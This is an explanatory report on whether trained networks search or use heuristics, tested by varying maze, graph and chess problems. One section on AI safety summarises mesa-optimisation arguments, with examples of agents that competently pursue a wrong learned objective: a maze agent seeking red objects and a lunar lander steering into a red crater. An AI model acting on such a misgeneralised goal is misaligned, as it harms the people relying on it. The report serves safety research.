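# Telling internal search from learned heuristics by changing the problem: what each account predicts and what the tests show

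## Two explanations of the same successful behaviour

A neural network that has learned to reach a goal, such as the exit of a maze or checkmate in chess, may do so in one of two broad ways. It may work out where several courses of action would lead and take the best one, which computer scientists call search or planning. Or it may use heuristics, rules of thumb learned in training that link features of the current situation to an action without computing its consequences. Both can produce the same correct moves. To find out which one a network uses, researchers can examine its internal workings or change the problem in a way that should be harder for one kind of system than the other.

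In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested DT-Net, a maze-solving network built by an earlier team. DT-Net takes a picture of a maze and returns a picture with the route marked in white. It is recurrent, meaning it runs the same block of computation repeatedly, so its users can allow it more rounds on a harder maze. It was trained on 50,000 mazes, all 9 by 9 squares. With 3,000 rounds, it solved every test maze at every size up to 99 by 99.

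One explanation is that DT-Net searches, tracing possible routes from the start, dropping those that hit a wall and keeping the one that reaches the end. The other is that it has learned a local rule called dead-end filling, which repeatedly fills in any square that has only one open neighbour and is neither the start nor the end. In a maze without loops, the squares still open when no more can be filled form the route. Each application of the rule uses only one square and its neighbours, so the rule never lays out or compares routes. It still works on mazes of any size, with larger mazes needing more rounds, so DT-Net's success on large mazes fits both explanations equally well.

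Mazes with loops distinguish dead-end filling from a search for the shortest route. No square on a loop is a dead end, so dead-end filling leaves every loop open, whereas a search would still find the shortest route. When Knutson and colleagues added loops, DT-Net's accuracy fell steeply, running it for more than thirty rounds did not help, and the loops stayed in its answers. Over 143,000 mazes, its output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including the mistakes. The shared mistakes are better evidence for dead-end filling than the fall in accuracy. DT-Net was trained on mazes without loops, so almost any mechanism might have failed on mazes with them, but few would have failed by leaving exactly those squares open. The match is imperfect, however. Dead-end filling still works when the start square has several open neighbours, but DT-Net's accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes dropped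 from 100% to 72% in that case.

### Search, heuristics and what lies between

From here on, search means choosing an action by comparing the predicted results of several possible courses of action. In situation *s*, a search generates candidate action sequences *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₖ, predicts the situation *T*(*s*, *c*ᵢ) that each would lead to, and gives that situation a value *V*. It then takes the first action of the candidate with the highest value. A heuristic is a learned rule that maps features of the present situation to an action or a rating without using *T* to predict results.

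*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar but slightly weaker definition of planning. An agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. An agent could meet this definition with one plan at a time, whereas search requires rival plans.

Another maze network, whose goal is a piece of cheese, provides an example of a heuristic. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) moved the cheese elsewhere in about 5,000 mazes and recorded whether the network went to the cheese or to the old corner. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after they controlled for the number of steps along the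 corridors. A system that only compared routes would not use straight-line distance, which can be read off the picture without working out any route.

The word "heuristic" has an older sense in game programming, where it means a component of a search. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, describes how programmers who had too many positions to enumerate added hand-made rules that rated positions or discarded moves before examining them. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked this way. Most strong game programs are hybrids, in which heuristics propose, prune, rate or override what a search considers.

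Pure cases exist mainly at the extremes. A look-up table, at one extreme, stores an answer for each situation it covers and has none for any other. Brute-force search, at the other, plays out every continuation. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) compares a memorised book of chess openings with a program that finds the same moves by searching. The program could be much shorter than the book, but it needs far more computation to run.

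Amortised search is closer to a look-up table, though still well short of one. It maps situations directly to actions and is trained to reproduce the choices that a search would make. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16, an engine that searches, to score every legal move in positions from 10 million human chess games. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the scores. A player that picks the move with the highest predicted score reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the site Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and memorisation cannot explain this result because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had occurred in training. No program outside the network looks ahead through possible moves. The network itself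 might still do some searching, because this kind of training is meant to produce a direct mapping but does not guarantee one. With enough layers, a network might reproduce a search's choices partly by searching.

Look-ahead means internally representing future moves and using them to choose the present one, whether or not the system compares several lines. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, reported it in the network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. On hard puzzles that the network solves, they could read from its internal activity its best move after the opponent's reply, and disturbing that activity made it less likely to choose the correct present move. Their evidence concerns the best line of play, and a network that followed one promising line to its end without considering another would have look-ahead without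 search.

### Why the question arose

Much of the interest comes from AI safety. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, defined an optimiser as a system that internally searches possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A trained network that fits this definition is a mesa-optimiser. Whether a system qualifies depends on its internal structure rather than its behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because its designer, not the cap, did the searching.

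The worry behind the definition is that training might produce a capable search with the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate expertly to the red objects.

They also gave a reason to expect search to emerge. Suppose training can supply *P* bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of policies still in the running, and suppose the environment has *N* kinds of instance, each needing a policy of its own. Training spends *f*(*x*) bits on producing a network able to do *x* bits of search when it runs. It spreads the remainder over the *N* instances as ready-made heuristics. Each instance then receives

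(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

bits in total, and training should favour the *x* that makes this sum largest. If *f* is smooth and each further bit of search costs more than the last, the maximum lies where *f*′(*x*) = *N*, provided *P* is large enough to pay for it. An extra bit of search at run time is therefore worth up to *N* bits of training, and varied environments push towards search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and they name a pressure in the other direction: a penalty on running time favours heuristics that training has computed in advance. They thought that most networks of their day were collections of tuned heuristics. Chess looked different to them. A plain value-predicting network that played it well would plausibly have to learn something like tree search. Ruoss and colleagues have since built a strong player of roughly that description, which leaves open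 whether the prediction holds inside it.

Barnett argued in *Malign generalization without internal search*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, that the danger does not depend on search. His thought experiment concerns a simulated lunar lander whose landing pad is always red in training, although what really marks a pad is a pair of flags. The lander learns a short list of cases. If red ground lies to the left, it fires the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%; if red ground lies to the right, it swaps the figures; if red ground lies directly below, it fires both at 35%. Faced with a blue pad and a red crater, the lander will steer competently into the crater. It never generates or compares plans, so a tool that inspected it for a search and an objective would find neither.

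Hubinger replied in the comments that one can describe such a system as an optimiser whose objective changes from case to case, and that a fixed list of cases is easy to inspect. Barnett answered that on those terms anything has an objective, even a calculator, so the description explains nothing. I see no way to settle their disagreement using the lander itself, since both men agree on what it does.

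Hubinger also suspected, though he said he was uncertain, that only optimisation produces abilities robust enough to pose a serious risk. On this view, the dispute is partly about how far competence carries over to unfamiliar problems, which researchers can test by changing the problem.

### Systems that mix the two

Barnett's lander is simple, but he acknowledged that a more capable agent of the same design might call subroutines, and that some of these might search, for example to compute the fastest route to Paris. A commenter wondered whether such an agent still differed in any important way from one that searches throughout. This difficulty is general, because there is no reason to expect trained networks to keep search and heuristics separate.

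Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* points to systems that the 2019 definition leaves out. Demski separates selection, which can try many options and get feedback on each, from control, which must steer along a single path through the world. A thermostat controls without selecting. A guided missile may use a simple model to predict and track its target but still steer by formula, without comparing plans. A chess program both selects and controls, since it uses search to control the course of a game.

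Learned search may also look unfamiliar. NicholasKees and janus suggest that it could operate on threats or constraints instead of moves, as when a chess player first considers what must be stopped. They add that transformers are poorly suited to textbook search. Information passes through the layers once, which limits the number of consecutive steps, and the layers do not share weights, so a routine needed at several points must be learned separately at each. They also allow that transformers may be just a "giant bag of heuristics".

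Leela's network gives the objection some support. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found puzzles where the correct move ranks first in the middle layers but not in the final one, even though the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues described is still operating. The late layers favour safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network against that preference, it recovered the correct move in 71.7% of these puzzles. Look-ahead and heuristics therefore coexist in this network, and in some positions the heuristics override the look-ahead.

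If networks normally mix search with learned heuristics, the question of whether a network "is" a searcher will often have no clear answer. A narrower question is how much the network's choices on a given set of problems depend on consequences it has worked out, how far ahead those consequences reach, and how many alternatives it compares. The answer can differ between networks, and between kinds of position for the same network.

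### Changing one property at a time

A controlled perturbation changes one property of a problem while keeping its rules, its goal and, as far as possible, its other properties the same. Knutson and colleagues took a similar approach when they varied maze size, loops and start position separately. If they had varied only size, DT-Net would have looked like a general maze solver.

Two properties of a problem matter throughout this report, its depth and its branching factor. Depth is the number of steps ahead that a system must consider to choose its present action correctly. This can differ from the length of the whole solution. In a maze, a long corridor with no turnings has a depth of almost zero, while a junction whose wrong branch runs for twenty squares before it closes can require a depth of twenty. The branching factor is the number of options available at each step, which in chess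 averages about 30 legal moves. As either property grows, a search has to do more computation. A heuristic doesn't necessarily have to, as long as the features it relies on stay in place, so the two accounts can predict different results when depth or branching factor increases.

Most of the evidence comes from three test beds. One is Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent on a small walled grid pushes boxes onto targets. The agent cannot pull boxes, so one careless move may make the puzzle unsolvable. The network most often studied on Sokoban is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory is laid out like the board, and the usual version runs through its three layers three times before each action. Its designers gave it no model of the game, yet Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced in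 its weights how it extends paths forward from boxes and backward from targets.

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. Most of the experiments here concern its policy network alone, which takes a position and returns probabilities for the possible moves in one forward pass (a single run from input to output with no intermediate text). This network is trained to predict the share of visits that the tree search gave each move, so it too is a product of amortised search. The original network also receives earlier positions from the game. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses a version fine-tuned to take only the current board, which lets researchers alter a single piece without inventing a game history to match.

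Path-finding on graphs is an even simpler task. A graph is a set of points joined by links, and the network must find a route along the links from one point to another. A maze without loops is a kind of graph called a tree. Researchers have also trained a transformer to find paths in small binary trees, where each point leads to at most two others. Experimenters can set the depth and branching factor of such a graph exactly, which neither Sokoban nor chess allows.

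## What each account predicts, worked out with numbers

Anyone who knows a problem's depth and branching factor can work out what an exhaustive search of it would cost. From the starting position, such a search examines the *b* positions one step away, then the *b*² positions two steps away, and so on down to depth *d*. Counting the start itself, the total is

1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d* = (*b*^(*d*+1) − 1) / (*b* − 1)

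In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, Helmert (2025) gives this figure for breadth-first search, which finishes each level before starting the next. Korf (1985), in *Depth-First Iterative-Deepening*, explained why examining the positions in another order does not help much. A search that skips even one position at depth *d* may miss the only one that contains the goal. His argument covers brute-force search, which uses only the starting position, the available moves and a test for the goal.

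Suppose a network can examine 10,000 positions before it must act. With three options at each step, it can search to depth 8, which takes 9,841 positions. With six options, it can search only to depth 5, which takes 9,331, so doubling the number of options reduces its search depth by three steps. Its success rate should also drop abruptly when the goal is deeper than it can search. With three options and a goal at depth 9, it can examine only 159 of the 19,683 positions at the last level, so it will find the goal less than 1% of the time.

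Extra time adds little search depth, because each further step multiplies the work by *b*. In Helmert's example, Rubik's cube has about 13 options per move, so a program that generates 100,000 positions a second reaches depth 4 in 0.3 seconds, depth 8 in about two and a half hours and depth 10 in 17 days.

These figures assume a tree, where only one route leads to each position. Korf drew a graph in which two links join each point to the next. With 21 points in a row, there are over a million routes from one end to the other, but a search that keeps a record of where it has been examines only 21 positions. In a maze, the number of squares limits such a search in the same way. The largest mazes in the DT-Net tests had 99 by 99 squares, or 9,801, so a search that kept a good record of visited squares and had a budget of 10,000 positions could examine every square, whatever the branching factor.

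If a system searches from both the start and the goal, and the two searches meet in the middle, each examines about *b*^(*d*/2) positions. The same budget then reaches 14 steps with three options and 8 steps with six. This works only if the system has the goal's location and can compute moves in reverse. The DRC network extends paths from both boxes and targets, so it may get a similar benefit in Sokoban.

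### Searching many branches at once

A neural network can examine many positions at once. From the starting square, it can mark every neighbouring square in the first round, all of their neighbours in the second, and so on. The number of rounds then equals the depth, and extra branches add squares to each round without adding rounds.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) compares how many steps different methods need on star graphs, where several arms of equal length lead out from a centre and the goal is at the end of one arm. With five arms of six points each, a wave that moves down all the arms together needs six steps, while trying the arms one by one can take about thirty. Tracing back from the goal also takes six steps, however many arms there are, because only one link leads from each point towards the centre. Backward tracing never compares courses of action, so by the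 definitions used here it is look-ahead without search. But its step count depends on depth and branching in the same way as the wave's, so a test that changes only those two properties cannot distinguish the two methods.

The wave needs few rounds but a lot of memory. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a two-layer transformer can run such a wave if its internal output is fed back as its next input without first being turned into a word. Each pass moves the wave one link further. *MUX* (2026) contains a similar proof, with one such input for each level of the search. In Zhu and colleagues' construction, every point has its own direction in the vector that carries the wave, so the vector needs at least as many entries as the graph has points. A trained network with a smaller vector might lose part of a wide wave, and branching would then hurt its performance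 after all.

The number of rounds can also grow much more slowly than the depth. Suppose each point in a graph carries a list of the points within four steps of it. Merging the lists of all the points on that list gives everything within eight steps, and another merger gives everything within sixteen. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, used this idea to prove that for every *k* of 3 or more there is a *k*-layer transformer with a look-ahead of

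*L* = 1 + 2^(*k*−3)

steps. The first layer records the two ends of each link. The second collects immediate neighbours, which gives a reach of one step, and each of the next *k* − 3 layers doubles that reach. The last layer picks out the options from which the goal is within reach. The step to the chosen option accounts for the extra 1 in the formula. Six layers look 9 steps ahead, eight look 33 ahead and thirteen look 1,025 ahead. Conversely, looking *d* steps ahead takes about 3 + log₂(*d* − 1) layers.

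The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether training would find them. Ma and Sojoudi did prove that training can produce a search, but for a two-layer network whose first layer they had fixed in advance. That network performs ordinary depth-first search, following one branch until it fails and then backing up. The look-ahead network also gets only a yes or no for each option, so it may take a long route when a shorter one exists. Its number of layers determines how far ahead it can look, and when the goal is further away, it falls back on depth-first search. Ma and Sojoudi do not guarantee that its look-ahead shortens the search in the worst case.

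In other proofs, the number of layers needed also grows with the logarithm of the distance, but the exact number varies. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied the simpler task of deciding whether any route joins two points, in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. They proved that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can do this for distances up to 3^*L*, so three layers cover 27 steps. They also proved that if its weights are non-negative, it must fail on some graph with a distance just beyond 3^*L*. The construction in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) needs 40 layers for a graph of 1,024 points, and two more each time the number of points doubles.

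A depth test that uses only shallow problems may not distinguish internal search from learned heuristics. An eight-layer network that doubles its reach would choose equally well at depth 5 and depth 30, and would start guessing only past depth 33. A heuristic whose cues stayed reliable would also have constant accuracy over that range.

### Learned rules and compounding errors

A heuristic's success depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data. Suppose a network has learned what to do at particular kinds of fork, and picks the right branch 99% of the time at common kinds but only 60% of the time at rare ones. In a maze with ten common forks, it completes the route 90% of the time (0.99^10). If the experimenter swaps three of them for rare forks, its success rate falls to 20% (0.99^7 × 0.6^3), even though the depth and the number of branches have not changed. A search that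 predicted the results of moves accurately would be unaffected.

Training can also determine whether a network learns a heuristic. Ye and colleagues analysed a shortcut that treats two points as connected if both have many links. It gives the wrong answer when the points lie in separate dense clusters, whatever the distances involved. The researchers proved that training graphs within the network's reach of 3^*L* steps favour the correct method, while a large share of connected graphs beyond that reach favours the shortcut. Their trained networks could contain a mixture of both methods. Two networks of identical design may therefore respond differently to the same test because one was trained on problems too large for it.

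Heuristics also have to be right repeatedly. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the attempt, a solution of *d* steps succeeds with probability *p*^*d*. At 95% per step, a twenty-step solution succeeds about 36% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show that success falls to a given rate *s* after ln *s* / ln *p* steps. Success falls to one half after about 14 steps at 95% accuracy and about 69 steps at 99%.

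A system that searches can produce the same curve. If it always finds the correct twenty-step plan but has a 5% chance of error at each step when carrying it out, it too will succeed 36% of the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, raised this objection to citing compounding errors as evidence that language models cannot plan. They argued that the formula describes a failure to carry out a plan, and that the model may still have learned a good plan.

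Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning by giving language models the plan. Each model received a table matching words to numbers. On each turn, it was given a word and had to add that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best completed fewer than half of its runs without error once the runs reached 15 turns. The errors were not independent. When the experimenters planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models became less accurate on later turns, so *p* was falling. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not show this effect.

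Scoring only the first move prevents later errors from affecting the result. Star graphs suit this because the first move is the only decision, and every later point has just one link onward. Consider a network that picks one of five ten-point arms at random and then follows links perfectly. If the experimenter supplies the correct route so far before each step, the network gets 92% of steps right on average, because it gets the first step right a fifth of the time and the other nine every time. Its first-move accuracy is 20%, which is chance. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes trained models that behave this way.

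Chance itself varies with the number of arms, so Xu and colleagues convert first-move accuracy into a skill score, where *k* is the number of arms:

skill = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

Guessing scores 0 and perfect play scores 1. An accuracy of 70% is a skill of 0.4 with two arms and 0.67 with ten.

The search itself can also make errors. If a system predicts each step of a line correctly 95% of the time, only 36% of its twenty-step predictions will be correct throughout, and its first moves will be less accurate as a result. A gradual fall in first-move accuracy with depth is therefore compatible with an error-prone search.

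### When heuristics guide a search

The predictions for a hybrid depend on what its heuristics do. Heuristics often estimate how far each position is from the goal, so that the search can drop lines that look too long. "Time complexity of iterative-deepening-A*" (Korf, Reid and Edelkamp, 2001) found that such an estimate in effect reduces the depth to be searched by a constant number of steps, without changing the branching factor. If the reduction is four steps, the search with a budget of 10,000 reaches about depth 12 with three options and depth 9 with six. Both are deeper than without the estimate, but doubling the branching factor still reduces the depth reached by three steps.

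A heuristic that discards three of six options restores the search's reach from 5 steps to 8, but if it discards the correct move, the search will never find it. This kind of hybrid should therefore fail on some shallow problems, those where the right move looks bad. In two-player games, a heuristic can also save work by putting the likeliest moves first. With perfect ordering, the work falls from about *b*^*d* to about *b*^(*d*/2), so searching a game with 36 options takes roughly as much work as searching one with six options without ordering.

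### The predictions side by side

A team training small transformers to find paths through mazes published a list of planned tests before it had any results. It expected a model that searched to handle unfamiliar mazes better than one that relied on memorised patterns. The team proposed to train on mazes of one size and test on another, and to change the method that generates the mazes. It also proposed to train on mazes with a single solution and test on ones with several, including open fields without walls. It would measure difficulty with a baseline solver that respects walls, never doubles back and picks at random at every fork. With five two-way forks, that solver has a 1 in 32 chance of success. The team also planned to score decisions at forks separately from whole routes, for much the same reason as scoring the first move.

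Some of these tests provide evidence about search only with extra assumptions. The team gave each square its own symbol, so a larger maze would contain symbols absent from the training data. Even a model that searched perfectly might fail there, as the team acknowledged. Success on larger mazes would not show that the model searches, either, as the DT-Net results showed. The team expected that any model that learned to search would also use heuristics.

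The table gives the main predictions, with the assumption behind each in brackets. Each prediction is for the skill score on the first move, with all other properties of the problem held fixed.

| Change | Step-by-step search | Parallel search | Heuristics | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater depth | Steep fall once the positions exceed the budget (the budget is fixed) | No change, then a steep fall when rounds or layers run out (the whole wave fits in memory) | Little change (the cues are as reliable on deep problems as on shallow ones) | A fall that starts later than for search alone (the heuristics rate positions well) |
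| More branching | The fall starts at a smaller depth (the search examines every option) | Little change (memory can hold a wider wave) | Little change (the extra options do not look attractive) | Little change if the extra options look bad (the heuristics discard by appearance) |
| More computing time | Gains that shrink as depth grows (the network spends the time on new positions) | Steady gains until the wave reaches the goal, then none (the network can repeat its step more often than in training) | No gain (the rule runs once) | Gains mainly where the right move looks bad (search can overrule the heuristics) |
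| Familiar subgoals in new combinations | No change (the search predicts results accurately in the new setting) | No change (the wave spreads correctly in the new setting) | A fall that grows with the rarity of the combination (the rules cover whole combinations) | A smaller fall (search checks how the subgoals interact) |
| Distractors resembling the goal | No change (the search recognises the real goal) | No change (the wave responds only to the real goal) | Errors towards the distractor (the rule uses the shared feature) | Errors that fade with more time (search can overrule the heuristics) |

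Varying the branching distinguishes step-by-step search from heuristics, but parallel search and heuristics may give similar results. Testing new combinations of familiar subgoals distinguishes parallel search from heuristics, but not from step-by-step search. Running both tests on the same network can therefore distinguish all three accounts.

Any of the bracketed assumptions may fail. Dead-end filling violates the assumption about computing time because it applies its rule many times. A gain from extra computing time, such as the thinking steps researchers give the Sokoban network, is therefore weak evidence of search unless they can rule out a repeated rule.

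Extra time must also mean a longer run, not just more attempts. *Let Me Think!* (2025) proves a limit for the task of choosing which of two points is connected to the start, on graphs whose shortest route grows in proportion to a number *d*. A run that can query the graph only as many times as the shortest route has links succeeds at most 1/2 + e^(−*d*/12) of the time. At *d* = 40, that limit is about 54%, barely better than chance. Taking a majority vote over many such runs helps little, because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with *d*.

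### How far one result should move a reader

How strongly a result favors one account over the other depends on how probable it was under each. The likelihood ratio is one probability divided by the other, and multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The probabilities in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose a network does well on problems of depth 7 with three options per step, and its skill falls when experimenters raise the number of options to six. This change increases the number of positions to search from 3,280 to 335,923. If the network searches step by step with a budget of about 10,000 positions, a fall is very likely, say 0.8, allowing for the chance that its budget is larger. If it uses heuristics, a fall is less likely, say 0.2, but still possible because the heuristics may favor some of the wrong new options. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 =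 4, which raises the probability of step-by-step search from 50% to 80% for a reader who thought the two accounts equally likely, and from 20% to 50% for a more doubtful one.

The fall in the skill score is weaker evidence that the network searches at all, because parallel search also makes a fall unlikely. Suppose the probability of a fall under parallel search is also 0.2, and the reader considers the two kinds of search equally plausible. The probability of a fall given some kind of search is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The ratio against heuristics drops to 2.5, which raises a reader's probability that the network searches from 50% to 71%. If the skill score had stayed level, the ratio would have been 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625, and the same reader should have lowered that probability from 50% to 38%.

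Whether the test can separate the two accounts depends on the depth. At depth 4, even six options require only 1,555 positions, well within the budget. A fall there would be no more likely under step-by-step search than under heuristics, so the ratio would stay close to 1 however many problems the experimenters ran.

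## Experiments that change depth and branching factor

### Star graphs

Star graphs allow the cleanest tests of depth and branching, because nothing near the start distinguishes the correct arm from the others. Bachmann and Nagarajan used them in 2024 to test planning in language models. Xu and colleagues then used them to measure how many steps ahead a network can look in one forward pass.

Suppose the centre is point 7 and three arms run outward from it: 7–2–9–4, 7–5–1–8 and 7–3–6–0. The network receives the nine links in random order, then the start (7) and the goal (8), and must name the first point on the route. The candidates 2, 5 and 3 each have one link to the centre and one link outward, and the experimenters assign the numbers at random, so neither a candidate's own links nor its number identifies the answer. The network can work backward from 8 to 1 to 5, which links to the centre,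 so the answer is 5. Searching outward along all three arms at once also takes three steps. Xu and colleagues left out arms of two points, where the answer is the point linked to the goal.

Each network trained on graphs of a single size and received feedback only on its final answer. The smallest, a transformer with eight layers and 1.6 million parameters, was trained from scratch on 100,000 graphs. The others were existing language models fine-tuned (trained further) on this task. The table gives the greatest depth each network learned and its skill score at that depth, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

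| Network | Steps learned | 2 arms | 3 arms | 4 arms | 5 arms | 10 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.04 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 4 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 5 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1.00 | 0.96 | −0.05 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

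Every network did no better than guessing one step deeper. Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, so they put solved examples in its prompt and switched off its written reasoning. It did better than guessing at up to seven steps. This criterion is lenient, because a model counts as reaching a depth if it does detectably better than chance with at least one number of arms. At six steps, GPT-5.4's skill ranged from 0.36 to 0.76.

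Extra arms and extra steps caused different failures. In training, a network first learned to name a neighbour of the centre, which is enough for chance-level accuracy. Its accuracy then either jumped to nearly 100% or stayed at chance while it memorised the training graphs. With ten arms, the small transformer never learned to name a neighbour reliably, which is why its skill was below zero. With four steps and fewer arms, it learned to name neighbours, but its accuracy never jumped. Larger models handled extra arms much more easily than extra steps. Qwen 2.5-7B was perfect with ten arms at three steps but failed at four steps with any number of arms. Graph size does not explain this difference, because GPT-4o solved graphs of 51 points (ten arms of five) but failed on graphs of 13 (two arms of six).

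The previous section predicted a steep fall with depth and little effect of branching for both a parallel search and tracing back from the goal. The errors fit tracing back better. When Xu and colleagues gave the fine-tuned models deeper graphs than they had trained on, many of the wrong answers were points on the correct arm, but too far out. For Qwen 2.5-7B these made up 95% of errors. A network that started at the goal and ran out of steps would stop at such a point, whereas a wave from the centre that ran out of steps would be no more likely to end on the correct arm than on any other. The small transformer's attention weights, which control how much it draws on each part of its input, also support tracing back. When it succeeded with three or more arms, it concentrated its attention on the links of the correct arm, and when it failed, it spread its attention evenly. So these networks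 probably look ahead without comparing several courses of action.

### Training on one depth or on many

Some of the failures in the table are strange, because fewer arms should be at least as easy for any search. Qwen 3-32B learned five-step graphs with four or five arms but not with two or three, and GPT-4o failed with four arms although it succeeded with ten. The likelier explanation is that only some training runs happened to learn the method.

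Other results also suggest that the depth limit comes from training. Qwen 3-32B, fine-tuned only on five-step graphs, stayed above chance at eight steps. Xu and colleagues put GPT-4o's limit at eight steps in their summary and at nine in their detailed results. Yet the same models learned nothing when trained directly on six, seven or eight steps, so they could carry out a computation that direct training had failed to teach them. A network trained only on eight-step graphs gets no reward for a method that works for three steps, and has to find the whole procedure at once.

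When Xu and colleagues taught models to write out the backward trace, the models solved twenty-step graphs after only 20 training updates. The researchers also trained the small transformer on written traces, then gradually removed the writing. The transformer could then solve six-step graphs with two arms in a single forward pass, twice the depth it had reached without this training. It evidently had the capacity for a longer trace than its original training had produced.

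In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov, Pawar and colleagues varied the mix of depths in training. Their six-layer transformers had to pick the next point on a route through graphs of up to 41 points with one-way links. They measured depth as the number of steps a network must explore before it has reached the goal or exhausted the alternatives. They trained one network on random graphs, which rarely need more than one or two steps. It did badly at five steps, even though a few five-step graphs had appeared in training. They trained another on graphs built so that shortcuts would not help, with all depths up to 20 equally common. That network solved nearly every test graph, including the random ones.

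A third network, trained on depths up to 12, also handled 13 and 14 but nothing deeper. A researcher who tested it only at depth 16 might conclude from its failure that it relied on heuristics. However, Saparov and colleagues altered the internal values of trained networks, traced the effects, and found that the networks compute, for each point, the set of points reachable from it. Each layer enlarges these sets by merging them, much as in Ma and Sojoudi's construction.

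Results also depend on what a network is trained to predict. Bachmann and Nagarajan reported that transformers trained in the usual way fail entirely on star graphs. Their networks trained on whole routes, with the correct earlier points supplied at each step, so they learned to follow links and guessed the opening choice. Xu and colleagues removed this shortcut by training networks to predict only the first point. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) describes another remedy, training the network to predict the next two points together. An eight-layer transformer trained this way showed the attention pattern of backward tracing on graphs with five arms of four points, a size at which Xu and colleagues' small transformer had failed.

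Better training does not remove every limit. Saparov and colleagues found that larger graphs were harder to learn and that adding parameters did not help. Networks that could write out a depth-first search learned more easily but still struggled as the graphs grew. However, if a network has trained on only one depth, its failure at a given depth is poor evidence against search, because a network capable of searching would often fail there too.

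### Larger mazes and differently built mazes

DT-Net, the recurrent maze solver, still worked at every increase in maze size, but so would dead-end filling. Each round of dead-end filling removes the last square of every dead end, so a side passage of 20 squares disappears in 20 rounds, and ten such passages also disappear in 20 rounds. If side passages branch off other side passages, the number of rounds depends on the longest chain. Dead-end filling therefore takes more rounds as depth increases but is largely unaffected by branching, like a wave that spreads through the maze.

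Knutson and colleagues separated the effect of maze size from that of the number of exits at the start square by changing how the mazes were built. They tested both DT-Net and PI-Net, another maze solver from earlier work, which repeats its computation until its internal state settles. PI-Net was less accurate than DT-Net on mazes larger than 59 by 59. Both had trained only on mazes whose start square had a single exit. When the start could have several exits, accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes fell to 94% for PI-Net and 72% for DT-Net. Accuracy kept falling as the number of exits rose, but the share of failures stayed roughly the same as the mazes grew, so the extra exits were a difficulty separate from size.

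Dead-end filling works for such starts, so DT-Net's procedure, which otherwise matches the rule closely, may include an assumption about the start square that always held in training. PI-Net matched the rule exactly far less often, but its answers frequently looked like dead-end filling with pieces of the route missing. A score that counts only exact matches would miss this resemblance.

Because DT-Net failed on mazes with loops, Knutson and colleagues retrained it on 9 by 9 mazes that contained them, made by opening each wall with a small probability. A probability of just 1% sharply raised its overall accuracy. But as they increased the share of loops in training, the retrained networks became worse at generalizing to larger mazes, and their answers no longer matched any algorithm the researchers could identify. The version trained without loops remained the best when only maze size changed.

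Making a maze larger and changing its structure therefore test different things. A larger maze of the same kind shows whether a network can repeat its procedure more times, while a maze with loops shows whether the procedure depends on the training mazes having none. A network can improve on one test while getting worse on the other.

Scoring can also hide what a network does. In one maze with a loop, IT-Net, a simpler relative of PI-Net that Knutson and colleagues trained themselves, returned an unbroken route of length 11 when the shortest had length 8. They counted only shortest routes as correct, so this answer scored the same as one that ran through a wall. But a system that finds a valid longer route is doing something different from dead-end filling, which would leave the whole loop in place.

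### Longer mates in chess

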